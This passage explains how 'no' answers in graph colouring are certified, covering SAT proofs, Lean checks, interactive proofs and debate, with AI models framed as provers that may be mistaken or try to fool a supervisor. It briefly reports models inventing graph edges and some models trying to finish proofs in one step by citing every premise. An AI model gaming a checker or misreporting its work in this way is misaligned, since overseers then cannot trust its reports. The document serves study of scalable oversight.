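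On graphs this small, a supervisor can usually get proper evidence by asking for it. Heyman and Zylberberg drew their 500 graphs from a larger set, in which all but one of the uncolourable eight-vertex graphs contain five vertices all joined to one another. She could require the model to name five such vertices, then check that the ten edges between them are on the list. That would confirm nearly every true "no". It would also expose the false "no" in the example above, because the list has no edge between 5 and 7. But larger graphs can need five colours without containing any such group.

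Test designers can avoid this difficulty by using only problems whose answers they know. Pati and colleagues gave a conventional solver up to an hour for each problem in *MathConstraint* and dropped the problems it could not settle. They then marked a model's "no" by comparing it with the solver's answer. A model that always answered "no" would score 30.7% on this test, and three of the twelve models scored lower than that without tools. Using this comparison as a training reward would therefore reward lucky guesses. A supervisor with a new problem also has no known answer to compare with.

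### Colouring as a list of clauses

A general way to prove that a graph has no colouring is to translate the question into logic. A *clause* is a list of statements of which at least one must be true. A *SAT solver* is a program that decides whether all the clauses in a collection can be true at once.

Take the ring of five exams again and add a sixth, French, that clashes with all of them. The school has three slots. Let A1 stand for "algebra is in slot 1", F3 for "French is in slot 3", and so on, which makes 18 statements. The clauses are of two kinds:

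- For each exam, a clause says that it has a slot, such as "A1 or A2 or A3". There are six of these.
- For each clash and each slot, a clause says that the two exams are not both in that slot, such as "not A1 or not B1". The graph has ten edges, so there are 30 of these.

No clause limits an exam to one slot. If a solution gave algebra two slots, we could cross out either one and all 36 clauses would still be true.

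Every timetable that works makes all the clauses true, and every way of making them all true gives a timetable that works. In this case there is neither. French takes one slot, which leaves two for a ring of five, and an odd ring needs three. A program can prove the same thing by adding these clauses one at a time:

```
1.  not F1 or not A2
2.  not F1
3.  not F2 or not A1
4.  not F2
5.  not A1
6.  (the empty clause)
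```

To check a line, we assume it is false and follow the consequences until some clause fails. For line 1, we assume French is in slot 1 and algebra in slot 2. The other exams can't use slot 1, so biology must be in slot 3, chemistry in 2 and drama in 3. Economics clashes with French, algebra and drama, which occupy all three slots, so the clause "E1 or E2 or E3" fails.

For line 2, we assume only that French is in slot 1. Line 1 now rules out slot 2 for algebra, so algebra is in slot 3, and the same consequences follow with slots 2 and 3 exchanged. Lines 3 and 4 repeat the argument for French in slot 2. French must then be in slot 3, and line 5 rules out slot 1 for algebra. That puts algebra in slot 2 and again leaves no slot for economics, this time without any assumptions. The last line records this contradiction as an empty clause. An empty clause contains no statement that could be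 true, so deriving it proves that the original 36 clauses can't all hold.

There are 3⁶ = 729 ways to assign the six exams to three slots, and these six lines rule them all out. Because the slots are interchangeable, we can assume French is in slot 1, and then two lines are enough. But "French is in slot 1" doesn't follow from the clauses, so a checker needs a rule that permits this step.

### How a solver's proof is checked

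A modern SAT solver finds such lines by trial and error. It guesses that some statement is true, follows the consequences, and repeats this until a clause fails, which is called a *conflict*. It then works out which guesses caused the conflict and adds a new clause that rules out that combination. A solver that guessed F1 and then A2 could learn line 1 this way. If the solver derives the empty clause, no solution exists.

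The solver only has to write each new clause to a file to produce a proof. A separate checker then applies the test we used above to each clause in order. The checker never has to guess, so it can be much simpler than the solver, whose many optimisations are a likely source of bugs. In one widely used format, LRAT, each line also lists the earlier clauses it depends on, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

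This is a certifying algorithm of the kind that McConnell and colleagues recommended, and a model can use it as well as a person can. In tests by Pati and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was right about whether a solution exists on 79.0% of problems without Python and SAT solvers, and on 94.2% with them. But if the model reports only that the solver found no solution, the supervisor still needs the file to check that claim.

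She also needs to know that the clauses describe her graph. If the model writes them and invents a single edge, that edge adds a few extra clauses, and the solver may then produce a valid proof about a different graph. As with a colouring checker, her own program should write the clauses from her own copy of the graph.

Jaeger's Petersen colouring conjecture concerns graphs in which every vertex has three edges and removing any single edge leaves the graph connected. It says that one can always colour the edges of such a graph with five colours so that edges that meet differ, and each edge together with the four edges it touches shows either exactly three colours or all five. In *A 112-Vertex Counterexample to the Petersen Coloring Conjecture*, Putman (2026) made extensive use of OpenAI's language models and found a graph with 112 vertices and 168 edges that has no such colouring.

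Readers can accept the result without trusting the models. Putman used separate programs to translate the question into clauses in two different ways, producing lists of 68,324 and 25,484 clauses. The solver CaDiCaL proved that neither list can be satisfied, and the checker drat-trim verified both proofs.

To test the translation, Putman ran the same programs on a graph that does have such a colouring, and the solver found one. This test would have exposed an error that made every graph appear uncolourable. Putman also tested the script that reads the checker's result. The output of a failed check contains the words "NOT VERIFIED", so a script that searched only for "VERIFIED" would accept it. Putman ran the script on such an output, and the script rejected it.

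### Models that write the proof themselves

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to write proofs of this sort without a solver. Seventy of the problems were about small graphs, typically with up to ten vertices, that have no 3-colouring. For each step of a proof, the model had to name the earlier statements it relied on, and a SAT solver checked that the step followed from them.

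A step could cite at most five statements. The researchers added this limit after OpenAI's models tried to finish in one step by citing all the premises. Such a step is correct, since the conclusion follows from the premises, but it leaves all the work to the checker.

The best models did well on the colouring problems, but models outside the top eight proved fewer than half of them. These problems were fairly easy because the graphs were dense. We can expect a ten-vertex graph at the sparse end of the range tested to contain about ten groups of four vertices that are all joined to one another, and any of these gives a short proof. Other kinds of logic problem in the same test were much harder, and no model reached 40% on the hardest kind.

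How the answers were marked matters more here than the scores. Pati and colleagues could mark a "no" only because they already knew the answer, whereas this checker would work just as well on a graph that nobody had solved.

### The 449-vertex graph

In November, Heule and Przybocki presented a graph with 449 vertices and 2,198 edges that needs exactly five colours (*From Two Heptagrams to a 449-Vertex 5-Chromatic Unit-Distance Graph*, 2026). Its vertices are points in the plane and its edges join points exactly one unit apart, so the whole plane also needs at least five colours if points one unit apart must differ in colour. The smallest such graph previously known had 509 vertices.

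A program can easily confirm that five colours are enough by checking the colouring in the paper, which takes 2,198 comparisons. Only the central vertex has the fifth colour, so the other 448 vertices need just four.

To show that four colours are not enough for the whole graph, Heule and Przybocki had to rule out 4⁴⁴⁹ assignments, a number with 271 digits. Their translation, the same one used for the exams, has 449 clauses for the vertices and 4 × 2,198 = 8,792 for the edges.

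They then helped the solver in two ways. First, they added redundant clauses stating that, of any two colours, at least one appears in each triangle. This must be true because a triangle's three corners use three of the four colours. Second, they used symmetry. The colours are interchangeable, so the central vertex can have colour 1. Its seven neighbours must then have colours 2, 3 or 4, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Many of these are equivalent, because the graph looks the same after a seventh of a turn and colours 2, 3 and 4 are still interchangeable. Using these symmetries and the fact that some colour must occur at least three times among the seven neighbours, they reduced the combinations to six cases.

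CaDiCaL refuted all six cases on an Apple M2 Pro chip. The easiest took 15 seconds and the hardest nearly an hour. Together they took 8,266 seconds, or about two hours and 18 minutes, and produced 73,305,873 conflicts. The number of conflicts is far smaller than the number of assignments, but more than 33,000 times the number of comparisons needed to confirm the 5-colouring.

A proof by cases can be wrong even if every case is handled correctly, because someone may overlook a case or appeal to a symmetry that the graph doesn't have. Heule and Przybocki therefore combined all the steps into a single proof that starts from only the plain clauses. The first part justifies the redundant clauses and the use of symmetry, the second refutes each case, and the third shows that the six cases cover every possibility. The proof format has a rule for symmetry arguments, and a checker called lsr-check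 verified the whole proof, including the reduction from 2,187 combinations to six cases.

The number of vertices doesn't determine how hard such a proof is. With a similar translation, CaDiCaL proved that the older 509-vertex graph has no 4-colouring in about three seconds, with some 70,000 conflicts. It needed only 224 seconds for the 1,233-vertex graph from which Heule and Przybocki cut their 449-vertex graph, even though the larger graph contains all of the smaller one.

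Any refutation for the smaller graph is also a refutation for the larger one, so the larger one can't require a longer proof. Its additional vertices and edges evidently let the solver reach a contradiction more quickly. Removing any vertex from the 449-vertex graph makes it four-colourable, so every valid refutation has to use all 449 vertices. A supervisor therefore can't estimate from the size of a graph how long she will wait for a "no".

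Heule and Przybocki also used proofs to find the graph. A trimmed proof shows which vertices the solver needed for the contradiction. They proved many times that the large graph has no 4-colouring, and kept the groups of vertices that appeared most often in the proofs. They then removed further groups as long as the graph still needed five colours.

### Why "no" has no short certificate in general

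Proofs like this can be long, and complexity theory gives reason to think that some graphs have no short ones. As explained in the first section, if every graph without a 3-colouring had a short certificate, NP would equal co-NP, which few researchers believe.

Nobody has proved that NP and co-NP differ, though. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if P equals NP, then NP equals co-NP.

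More is known about particular kinds of proof. Every clause that an ordinary SAT solver learns can be derived by *resolution*, a rule that combines two clauses into a third. For example, it derives "A2 or B3" from "F1 or A2" and "not F1 or B3". Complexity theorists have proved that the shortest resolution proof is almost always exponentially long for random graphs with a fixed ratio of edges to vertices that is high enough to rule out a 3-colouring. A solver limited to resolution therefore almost always needs exponential time on such graphs, however it chooses its guesses. The strongest proof formats allow other steps, including symmetry arguments and new definitions, and nobody has proved a similar limit for them.

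Certificates don't have to consist of clauses. De Loera, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Expressing Combinatorial Optimization Problems by Systems of Polynomial Equations and the Nullstellensatz*, used algebra. The three colours are the three complex numbers whose cube is 1, and the equations are

x³ − 1 = 0 for every vertex x, and x² + xy + y² = 0 for every edge between x and y.

If x and y are the same colour, the left side of the second equation is 3x², which isn't zero. If they differ, it is zero, because x³ − y³ = (x − y)(x² + xy + y²) and x³ = y³. So the equations have a solution exactly when the graph has a 3-colouring. If there is no solution, then by a theorem of Hilbert one can multiply the left sides by suitable polynomials so that the products add up to 1. Those polynomials are the certificate, and a program checks it by multiplying everything out and confirming that only the 1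 remains. A colouring would make every left side zero, so the sum could not be 1.

For the six exams, the polynomials need degree four. De Loera and colleagues proved that no graph has a certificate of lower degree, and that degree four is enough for every graph that contains an odd ring with a hub or four vertices all joined to one another. In their experiments they found no graph that needed more. But unless P = NP, no fixed degree is enough for every graph. Polynomials of a fixed degree can be found by solving linear equations, which takes polynomial time, so if one degree were always enough, we could decide 3-colourability in polynomial time.

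All of this depends on unproved assumptions or on a particular form of proof, but in local certification the gap between "yes" and "no" answers has been proved. In *Reductions in Local Certification*, Esperet and Zeitoun (2025) study networks in which each vertex checks a claim about the network using only its own certificate and those of its neighbours. If the claim is true, every vertex must accept, and if it is false, at least one must reject whatever the certificates contain.

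Proving that a graph is 3-colourable takes two bits per vertex, enough to record the vertex's colour, however large the graph is. Proving that a graph with n vertices is not 2-colourable takes a number of bits per vertex that grows like the logarithm of n. Göös and Suomela showed that certificates proving a graph is not 3-colourable need on the order of n²/log n bits per vertex, which is almost as many as the n² or so bits it takes to give each vertex a description of the entire graph.

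The argument uses graphs made of two halves with only a few connecting vertices. If the certificates were shorter, two uncolourable graphs would have identical certificates on those connecting vertices. One could then join half of the first graph to half of the second to make a 3-colourable graph. Every vertex in it would have the same local information as before, so all of them would accept the false claim that the graph has no 3-colouring. The result holds even if each vertex has unlimited computing power, but it doesn't settle whether NP equals co-NP, because that question is about a single checker that can read the whole graph.

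These results all concern a checker that reads a fixed certificate. A checker that can question the solver may be able to check a "no" answer without reading a long proof.

### Certifying an exact chromatic number

A school that wants the shortest possible exam period needs to find the chromatic number. To certify that this number is k, a solver has to supply a proper colouring with k colours and a proof that k − 1 colours are not enough. For the six exams, the colouring is a timetable with four slots, which takes ten comparisons to check, and the proof is the six-line one that three slots are too few. For the 449-vertex graph, the evidence is the printed colouring and the proof from 73 million conflicts.

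If the second part is missing, the supervisor knows only that the chromatic number is at most k. She can often narrow this down with little computation. Suppose a solver finds a timetable with 12 slots, and she also has a list of nine exams that all clash with one another. Checking the list takes 36 look-ups and confirms that at least nine slots are necessary, so the minimum is between nine and 12. She can then decide whether saving up to three slots is worth a longer search. If a SAT solver produces a proof that 11 slots are too few, and the proof passes the check, she can stop looking. If the solver runs out of time, she still has a timetable that works but doesn't know whether a shorter one exists.

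## An AI proof that the plane needs at least six colours

The 449-vertex graph relates to the *Hadwiger–Nelson problem*. Heule and Przybocki recount that Edward Nelson asked in 1950 how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is the chromatic number of the infinite graph whose vertices are the points of the plane and whose edges join every pair of points at distance 1.

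Seven colours are enough. The plane can be covered with regular hexagons of side 0.45, coloured in a repeating pattern in which each hexagon and its six neighbours all have different colours. Two points in the same hexagon are at most 0.9 apart, and two points in different hexagons of the same colour are at least 1.19 apart, so points of the same colour are never exactly one unit apart.

Three colours are too few. Two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 form a rhombus when they share a side. The corners at the ends of that side need different colours, so with only three colours, the rhombus's two far corners must both have the third. Two of these rhombuses can share a far corner and be turned about it until their other far corners are one unit apart. Those two corners then need different colours, but both must match the shared corner. The resulting graph, called the Moser spindle,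 has seven vertices and 11 edges.

For decades nobody could improve on these bounds of four and seven. In 2018, de Grey found a graph that needs five colours and confirmed this with a computer search. The graph had 1,567 vertices at first and 1,585 after de Grey fixed a bug, according to the blog post *Amazing progress on longstanding open problems*.

*The Euclidean plane is not five colorable*, an OpenAI paper dated 23 September 2026, then proved that five colours are too few. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the proof. The plane therefore needs either six or seven colours, and Davies (2026) conjectures in *Measurable obstructions for unmeasurable colourings* that the number is six.

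### When checking a colouring is expensive

A loop over the edges can't check a colouring of the plane, because it would never end. We can still check the hexagon colouring, since a short rule describes it and one geometric argument covers every pair of points. But most colourings of the plane have no finite description.

Something similar happens with a finite graph if its description is much shorter than the graph. Suppose the vertices are all the 100-bit strings, and a small circuit of logic gates computes whether an edge joins any two of them. The circuit may fit on a page, but the graph has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ vertices. The checker from the first section still takes time proportional to the size of the graph, which is now exponential in the length of the input.

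In the 1980s, complexity theorists proved that 3-colourability for graphs described by circuits is complete for *NEXP*, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a program can check in exponential time, with a certificate that may be exponentially long. NEXP provably contains problems outside NP, so no kind of short, quickly checkable certificate can work for every 3-colourable graph described by a circuit, whether or not P equals NP.

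A solver could supply a second circuit that computes each vertex's colour. The supervisor could then look up any colour quickly, but she would still have to check that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Suppose the first circuit joins two strings whenever the pair makes some logical formula true, and the second colours every vertex red. The colouring is proper only if no two different strings make the formula true. Like "no colouring exists", this is a claim that something doesn't exist, and it may need an equally long proof.

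### A finite graph that nobody has found

In 1951, de Bruijn and Erdős published a theorem that an infinite graph is k-colourable if every finite part of it is. The idea is easiest to see when the vertices form a list, v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on. For each n, we take a proper colouring of the first n vertices. There are infinitely many of these colourings and only k colours, so some colour occurs at v₁ in infinitely many of them. We give v₁ that colour and keep only the colourings that use it there. Infinitely many remain, so we can do the same for v₂, and so on.

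This gives every vertex a colour. For any two vertices joined by an edge, some proper colouring of a finite part assigns them the colours we chose, so those colours differ. The plane has too many points to list, so the general proof uses the axiom of choice. Mathematicians call this a *compactness* argument.

Because five colours are not enough for the plane, some finite unit-distance graph must need six. The theorem gives no bound on how many points such a graph has. OpenAI's proof doesn't exhibit one either, as Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of the proofs OpenAI released. A program that tested every finite unit-distance graph for a 5-colouring would eventually find one that has none, but nobody knows how long that would take. After de Grey's result, members of the collaborative Polymath16 project looked for graphs needing more than five colours, according to *Coloring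 Monomial Cayley Graphs* (2026), but the lower bound stayed at five.

### Why irregular colourings do not help

A colouring of the plane can be so irregular that its colours have no well-defined area. Colouring part of a line can produce a similar irregularity. Suppose the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are integers, are red if a is even and blue if a is odd. Numbers that differ by 1 always have different colours, but red and blue numbers lie arbitrarily close together everywhere on the line. For example, 0 is red and 5√2 − 7, about 0.07, is blue.

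If every colour covers a *measurable* set, meaning one with a well-defined area, mathematicians can use averages over areas. Falconer used this method in 1981 to prove that measurable colourings need at least five colours, more than 35 years before de Grey proved it for all colourings. In 1984, Székely conjectured that non-measurable colourings sometimes need fewer colours than measurable ones. Davies proved that this never happens for unit distances in four or more dimensions, and hoped to extend the method to the plane.

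OpenAI's proof gets round the problem in the plane by a different route. Hoff, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Euclidean Ramsey Theory for Lines and Finite Configurations*, explain its central theorem and how to apply it. With Xie's outline of the rest, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a proper 5-colouring exists. Keep only the points whose coordinates are *algebraic*, meaning solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients. These points do form a list.
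2. Shift and rotate the colouring in more and more ways, and average the results. In the limit this gives a random proper colouring with the same statistics at every place and in every direction.
3. For one of the colours, let C(r) be the probability that two points at distance r both have it. Break C down into waves, some continuous and some wildly discontinuous.
4. Show that the discontinuous waves cancel at every distance except zero, and discard them. What remains is a measurable colouring in a weaker sense, in which almost no two points one unit apart match.
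5. Prove that no such measurable colouring with five colours exists.

The fourth step contains the central theorem. In the notation of Hoff and colleagues, it gives

C(r) = ∫ J₀(tr) dν(t) for r > 0, and C(0) = ν([0, ∞)) + a.

Here J₀ is a wave averaged over all directions, ν measures how much each frequency t contributes, and a is the total contribution of the discontinuous waves. Since a appears only in C(0), these waves can't change the probability that two different points match.

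Suppose, for comparison, that each point were assigned one of five colours independently at random. Then C(0) would be 1/5 and C(r) would be 1/25 at every other distance, so a would be 4/25. The colouring would be as irregular as possible, but C(1) would still be 1/25, and it must be zero in a proper colouring.

The fifth step uses geometry and topology. Two points 60° apart on a unit circle are one unit from each other, so they can't have the same colour. The proof uses facts like this to show that, around a given centre, at most two colours are possible in almost every direction. It then turns the colouring into a continuous map to a network of five nodes, one for each colour, and derives a contradiction from the loops the map must make.

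Hoff and colleagues describe the techniques as entirely new, and they have already used the central theorem to prove results of their own. For example, they consider red and blue colourings of the plane in which no two red points are one unit apart. They prove that every such colouring contains seven blue points in a row, each one unit from the next, improving on the previous record of five.

### What a Lean check establishes

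Few readers can judge an argument like this, and they have no finite graph to test instead. But the proof also exists in a form that a computer can check. *Lean* is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The Lean version has about 24,500 lines, by Xie's count, but the theorem itself fits on one. Written out, it amounts to this:

```
¬ ∃ c : ℂ → Fin 5, ∀ x y : ℂ, dist x y = 1 → c x ≠ c y
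```

ℂ stands for the complex numbers, which serve as the points of the plane, and `Fin 5` is a set with five elements. The line means that the points cannot be coloured with five colours so that any two points at distance 1 get different colours. It does not require the colouring to be measurable.

If Lean accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms. As with the colouring checker, this holds no matter who wrote the proof or why. A reader can skip the 24,500 lines of proof, but she still has to check that the one-line statement means what she thinks it does.

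A small change to the formal statement can make the theorem trivial. If someone wrote `dist x y ≤ 1` instead of `dist x y = 1`, the requirement that x and y have different colours would also apply when they are the same point. No colouring can meet that requirement, because a point can't have a different colour from itself. Lean would accept a very short proof of the theorem, but the proof would be worthless as evidence that the plane needs at least six colours.

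A subtler mistake is to choose the wrong type for the points. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, the distance between two pairs of real numbers in `ℝ × ℝ` is the larger of their horizontal and vertical differences, so the four corners of a unit square are all at distance 1 from one another. A formal theorem that "the plane" needs at least four colours would then follow from a single square, without the Moser spindle, and would be about the wrong geometry. The claim that five colours are too few would be false, because four are enough with this distance.

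Statements are easier to check when they are short and use definitions that many people have already examined. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) make this point in *On mass-produced math* about another of OpenAI's results, which excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function from part of the region where they could lie. The formal statement of that result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so it would be hard to rig.

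The reader should also check the axioms, because a Lean file can introduce its own, and a dishonest or confused author could assume the theorem as one. A Lean command lists every axiom a proof depends on, and the list also shows whether the author has marked any gaps to fill in later. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal.

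Finally, she relies on the program that checks the proof. Lean passes every proof to a *kernel*, a comparatively small part of the system that applies the basic rules. Only a bug in the kernel could make Lean accept a false theorem. She can guard against this by checking the proof again with a kernel that other people have written. OpenAI's files include a configuration for a program called comparator, which tests whether a submitted proof proves the agreed statement. Xie notes that the configuration leaves an optional second kernel, nanoda, switched off, though a reader can switch it on for extra assurance.

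People and programs share the work in the same way on Lean's formalisation leaderboard. People carefully review newly proposed problems before they enter the benchmark, and a program called comparator verifies the solutions automatically.

Long proofs take computing time, but they need not be more work for the reader. OpenAI's paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, as Leech and colleagues note, but a reader who relies on its Lean version needs to understand only the nine-line statement and the definitions it uses.

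A proof's length in lines is also a poor guide to its computing time. In 2024, Nesterov announced a Lean proof of de Grey's earlier bound, that four colours are too few. It uses a SAT solver and a graph with 510 vertices, and according to its documentation, building the proof takes about an hour and more than 20 gigabytes of memory. The proof that five colours are too few uses no SAT solver.

### One proof among hundreds

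OpenAI published the result on 6 October with hundreds of others. By Leech and colleagues' count, the release had 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 the model had attempted. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A solver that succeeds on fewer than one problem in ten is still very useful if a checker can pick out the successes.

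Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) records OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They add that nobody had by then confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this takes a few minutes for the plane, but it may take an expert much longer for a theorem about newly defined objects.

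The Straits Times reported in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that mathematicians were split between excitement and alarm, with worries about peer review and the future of graduate study. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) for keeping human understanding at the centre, partly because people who understood the new ideas could find more uses for them. A Lean check doesn't supply that understanding. Hoff and colleagues could reuse the central theorem only because they had found out what it meant and where it applied.

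### AI-written programs and independent checkers

A person who works with AI can also combine Lean with the SAT proofs of the previous section. In *The Chromatic Number of the Minkowski Plane*, Wong (November 2026) studied colourings of planes where distance is defined so that the points one unit from a given point form a regular polygon instead of a circle. Earlier researchers had proved that at least five colours are necessary for polygons with 8, 10 and 12 sides. Wong proved the same for 14, 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 sides, using graphs with between 225 and 5,577 vertices.

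Under Wong's direction, AI assistants helped write the search programs, the checking programs, the Lean files and the text. Wong then went through every written argument line by line and ran all the checks himself. The checks cover three separate claims.

The first claim is that every edge has length exactly 1. A program that works with decimals can't normally tell 1 from a number extremely close to it, so Wong used exact arithmetic in two programs. A third used decimals together with a lemma about how close to 1 a wrong length can be. For the graph with 5,577 vertices, any length other than 1 must differ from 1 by at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the computed lengths were within 2 × 10⁻⁵⁷ of 1. The three programs share no code, and the claim also has a proof in Lean.

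The second claim is that the graph has no 4-colouring. The solver CaDiCaL refuted the corresponding clauses, and three proof checkers accepted the refutation in some form. One of them, cake_lpr, comes with a formal proof that it works correctly. For the graph with 5,577 vertices, the solver took about ten minutes, and cake_lpr checked a 2.3-gigabyte proof file in under a minute.

The third claim connects the other two. Lean proves that if no assignment satisfies the clauses, the plane needs at least five colours, but it doesn't replay the solver's proof that no assignment does. The theorem's clauses must be the ones the solver refuted, because otherwise the two proofs could both be correct but concern different graphs. To check this, a Lean program writes the clauses to a file, and Wong confirmed that this file matches the solver's byte for byte.

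The assistants could have made the same mistake in all three edge-checking programs, even though the programs share no code. But the assistants didn't write Lean's kernel, CaDiCaL or cake_lpr. If an assistant had put a wrong edge into a graph, Lean would have rejected the proof that the edge has length 1. An assistant could still have defined the polygon's distance wrongly in Lean, and someone has to read that definition to rule this out.

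## Questioning a prover one does not trust: interactive proofs and debate

Lean and the SAT proof checkers read a complete proof. For some graphs without a proper colouring, even the shortest proof may be too long to read or write down. A supervisor can then look at randomly chosen places in the proof, or ask the solver questions. Complexity theorists call the solver in this setting a *prover*. As before, the prover may be mistaken or trying to fool her.

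### Spot checks

Suppose a prover submits a colouring of the 449-vertex graph in which one of the 2,198 edges has both ends the same colour. If the supervisor checks 100 random edges, she misses the clash with probability (1 − 1/2198)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. To catch it 95% of the time, she would have to check 95% of the edges. If a tenth of the edges clashed, 100 random checks would miss them all only about once in 38,000 times. Spot checks therefore work well against careless provers who leave many clashes, but are likely to miss a single clash left by a dishonest one.

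*Probabilistically checkable proofs* solve this by spreading every error over the whole certificate. For 3-colouring, one translates the graph G into a larger graph G′. If G is 3-colourable, a colouring of G gives a colouring of G′. If it isn't, every assignment of three colours to G′ has clashes on at least a fixed share of the edges, however large G is. The prover colours G′ instead of G, so the number of edges the supervisor has to check no longer depends on the size of the graph.

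The general result, the PCP theorem, covers every problem in NP. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states that a test that reads only three random bits of a suitably encoded solution gives information about whether the solution is correct. If each test exposed a false proof half the time, 20 independent tests would all miss it less than once in a million.

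The prover has to fix its colouring before the supervisor chooses where to look. Otherwise it could invent two different colours for the ends of whichever edge she names. The prover can commit itself by first sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole proof, then showing that each part it reveals matches the fingerprint. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, trace such methods to work by Kilian and Micali and note that their descendants are already widely used. The guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power.

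Somebody still has to write the whole certificate, though, even if the supervisor reads only a few bits of it.

### Counting colourings with the sumcheck protocol

A checker who can question a prover may not need a written proof. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, introduced the *sumcheck protocol*, in which a prover claims that a very long sum has a certain total and a checker tests the claim without adding up the terms. If the sum counts a graph's proper colourings, a total of 0 means the graph has none.

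Take a triangle with vertices a, b and c, and two colours, 0 and 1. The expression

d(a, b) = a + b − 2ab

is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are the same. Multiplying over the three edges gives

g(a, b, c) = d(a, b) × d(b, c) × d(a, c),

which is 1 for a proper colouring and 0 for any other. The sum of g over all eight assignments is therefore the number of proper colourings, which is 0 for the triangle.

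The protocol works because we can also calculate g for numbers that aren't colours, such as a = 5. These values have no meaning for the graph, but a prover that starts from a false total will almost always end up with a wrong value at a random point.

To keep the numbers small, the prover and the checker use only remainders after division by a prime p. With p = 101, an honest run might go like this:

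1. The prover claims that the total is 0. It replaces a by an unknown X, adds up g over the four choices of b and c, and sends the result, 2X(1 − X). The checker confirms that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 0. It then picks a random number for a, say 5. The polynomial's value there is −40, which leaves remainder 61.
2. With a = 5 and b replaced by Y, the prover adds up g over the two choices of c and sends (5 − 9Y)(9Y − 4). The values at 0 and 1 are both −20, and they add up to −40 as required. The checker picks b = 3, where the value is −506, or 100.
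3. With c replaced by Z, the prover sends −22(3 − 5Z)(5 − 9Z). The values at 0 and 1 are −330 and −176, which add up to −506. The checker picks c = 2, where the value is −2,002, or 18.
4. The checker calculates g(5, 3, 2) from its own list of edges. This is (−22) × (−7) × (−13) = −2,002, so the checker accepts.

The first message is easy to verify by hand. If b and c are equal, d(b, c) is zero. The other two choices of b and c each contribute X(1 − X).

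Now suppose the graph has no edge between a and c, so it has two proper colourings. A prover that has invented the missing edge, as the reasoning models often did, still claims that there are none. It can send the same three polynomials, and all the additions come out right. But in the last step the checker multiplies over only the two real edges and gets (−22) × (−7) = 154, which is 53 modulo 101. The prover's polynomial gave 18, so the checker rejects the claim.

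A cleverer prover would adapt its messages, but this rarely helps. If the prover in the triangle example claims a false total, the values of its first polynomial must add up to that total, so it can't be the true polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points, so the randomly chosen a is one of those points with probability at most 2/p. Otherwise, the prover has to defend a false value in the next round, where the same argument applies. In the last step, the checker calculates the value itself. Over three rounds, the chance of accepting a false count is at most 6/p.

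With p = 101 this bound is about 6%, and with a prime near 2⁶¹ it is less than three in a billion billion. For a graph with m edges and two colours, the bound is 2m/p. The prime must also exceed the number of assignments, or a nonzero count that is a multiple of p would look like 0.

The prover must not learn the random numbers early. If it knew that a would be 5, it could send a polynomial with the false total and the correct value at 5, and answer honestly from then on.

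For the 449-vertex graph and four colours, a similar protocol takes 449 rounds, and the error is at most 13,188/p. A laptop could do the checker's part in moments, even if p has over 270 digits. The prover's part is much harder. Its first message is a sum over some 4⁴⁴⁹ assignments, and all known general methods of counting colourings take exponential time, though some are faster than counting one at a time. The SAT solver is far quicker because a contradiction lets it discard a huge family of assignments at once, so an ordinary long proof is much more practical for this graph.

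### IP = PSPACE

The class *IP* contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a prover can establish by answering questions from a polynomial-time checker that uses random numbers. The prover has unlimited computing power, but whatever it does, the checker may accept a false "yes" only with small probability. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir, building on work by Lund and colleagues, proved that the two classes are the same, a result that *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) calls surprising.

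Deciding whether a graph has no 3-colouring is in PSPACE, since a program can try one colouring after another in the same memory. So a polynomial-time checker can confirm a "no" by questioning a prover, even if NP and co-NP differ. This is possible because the prover has to answer questions it can't predict and the checker accepts a tiny risk of error, whereas a certificate in NP is a fixed text and its checker makes no errors.

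The theorem doesn't extend to questions that need human judgement. A lawyer can say whether clause 5 of a contract is fair, but the sumcheck protocol would need a formula for fairness that also gives values for inputs that don't represent any clause. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that both IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false in general when a computation can consult a black box such as a human judge. They address this by adding a second prover.

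### Debate between two provers

An opponent, meaning a second model rewarded for finding faults, can make a spot check reliable. In the colouring with one clashing edge, 100 random checks usually missed that edge. The opponent can name it, and the supervisor then compares only the colours at its two ends.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on this principle. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

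One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is false, at least one of the counts for the halves must be false too, and Bob points out a false one. Alice then splits that half, and after about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. This takes the judge some addition and one primality test, which is far less work than counting the primes directly. Bob's choices play the role of the random numbers in the sumcheck protocol.

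Irving and colleagues proved that debates of polynomial length can settle every question in PSPACE if the judge is a polynomial-time program and both debaters play perfectly. Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result still holds when the judge can consult a black box.

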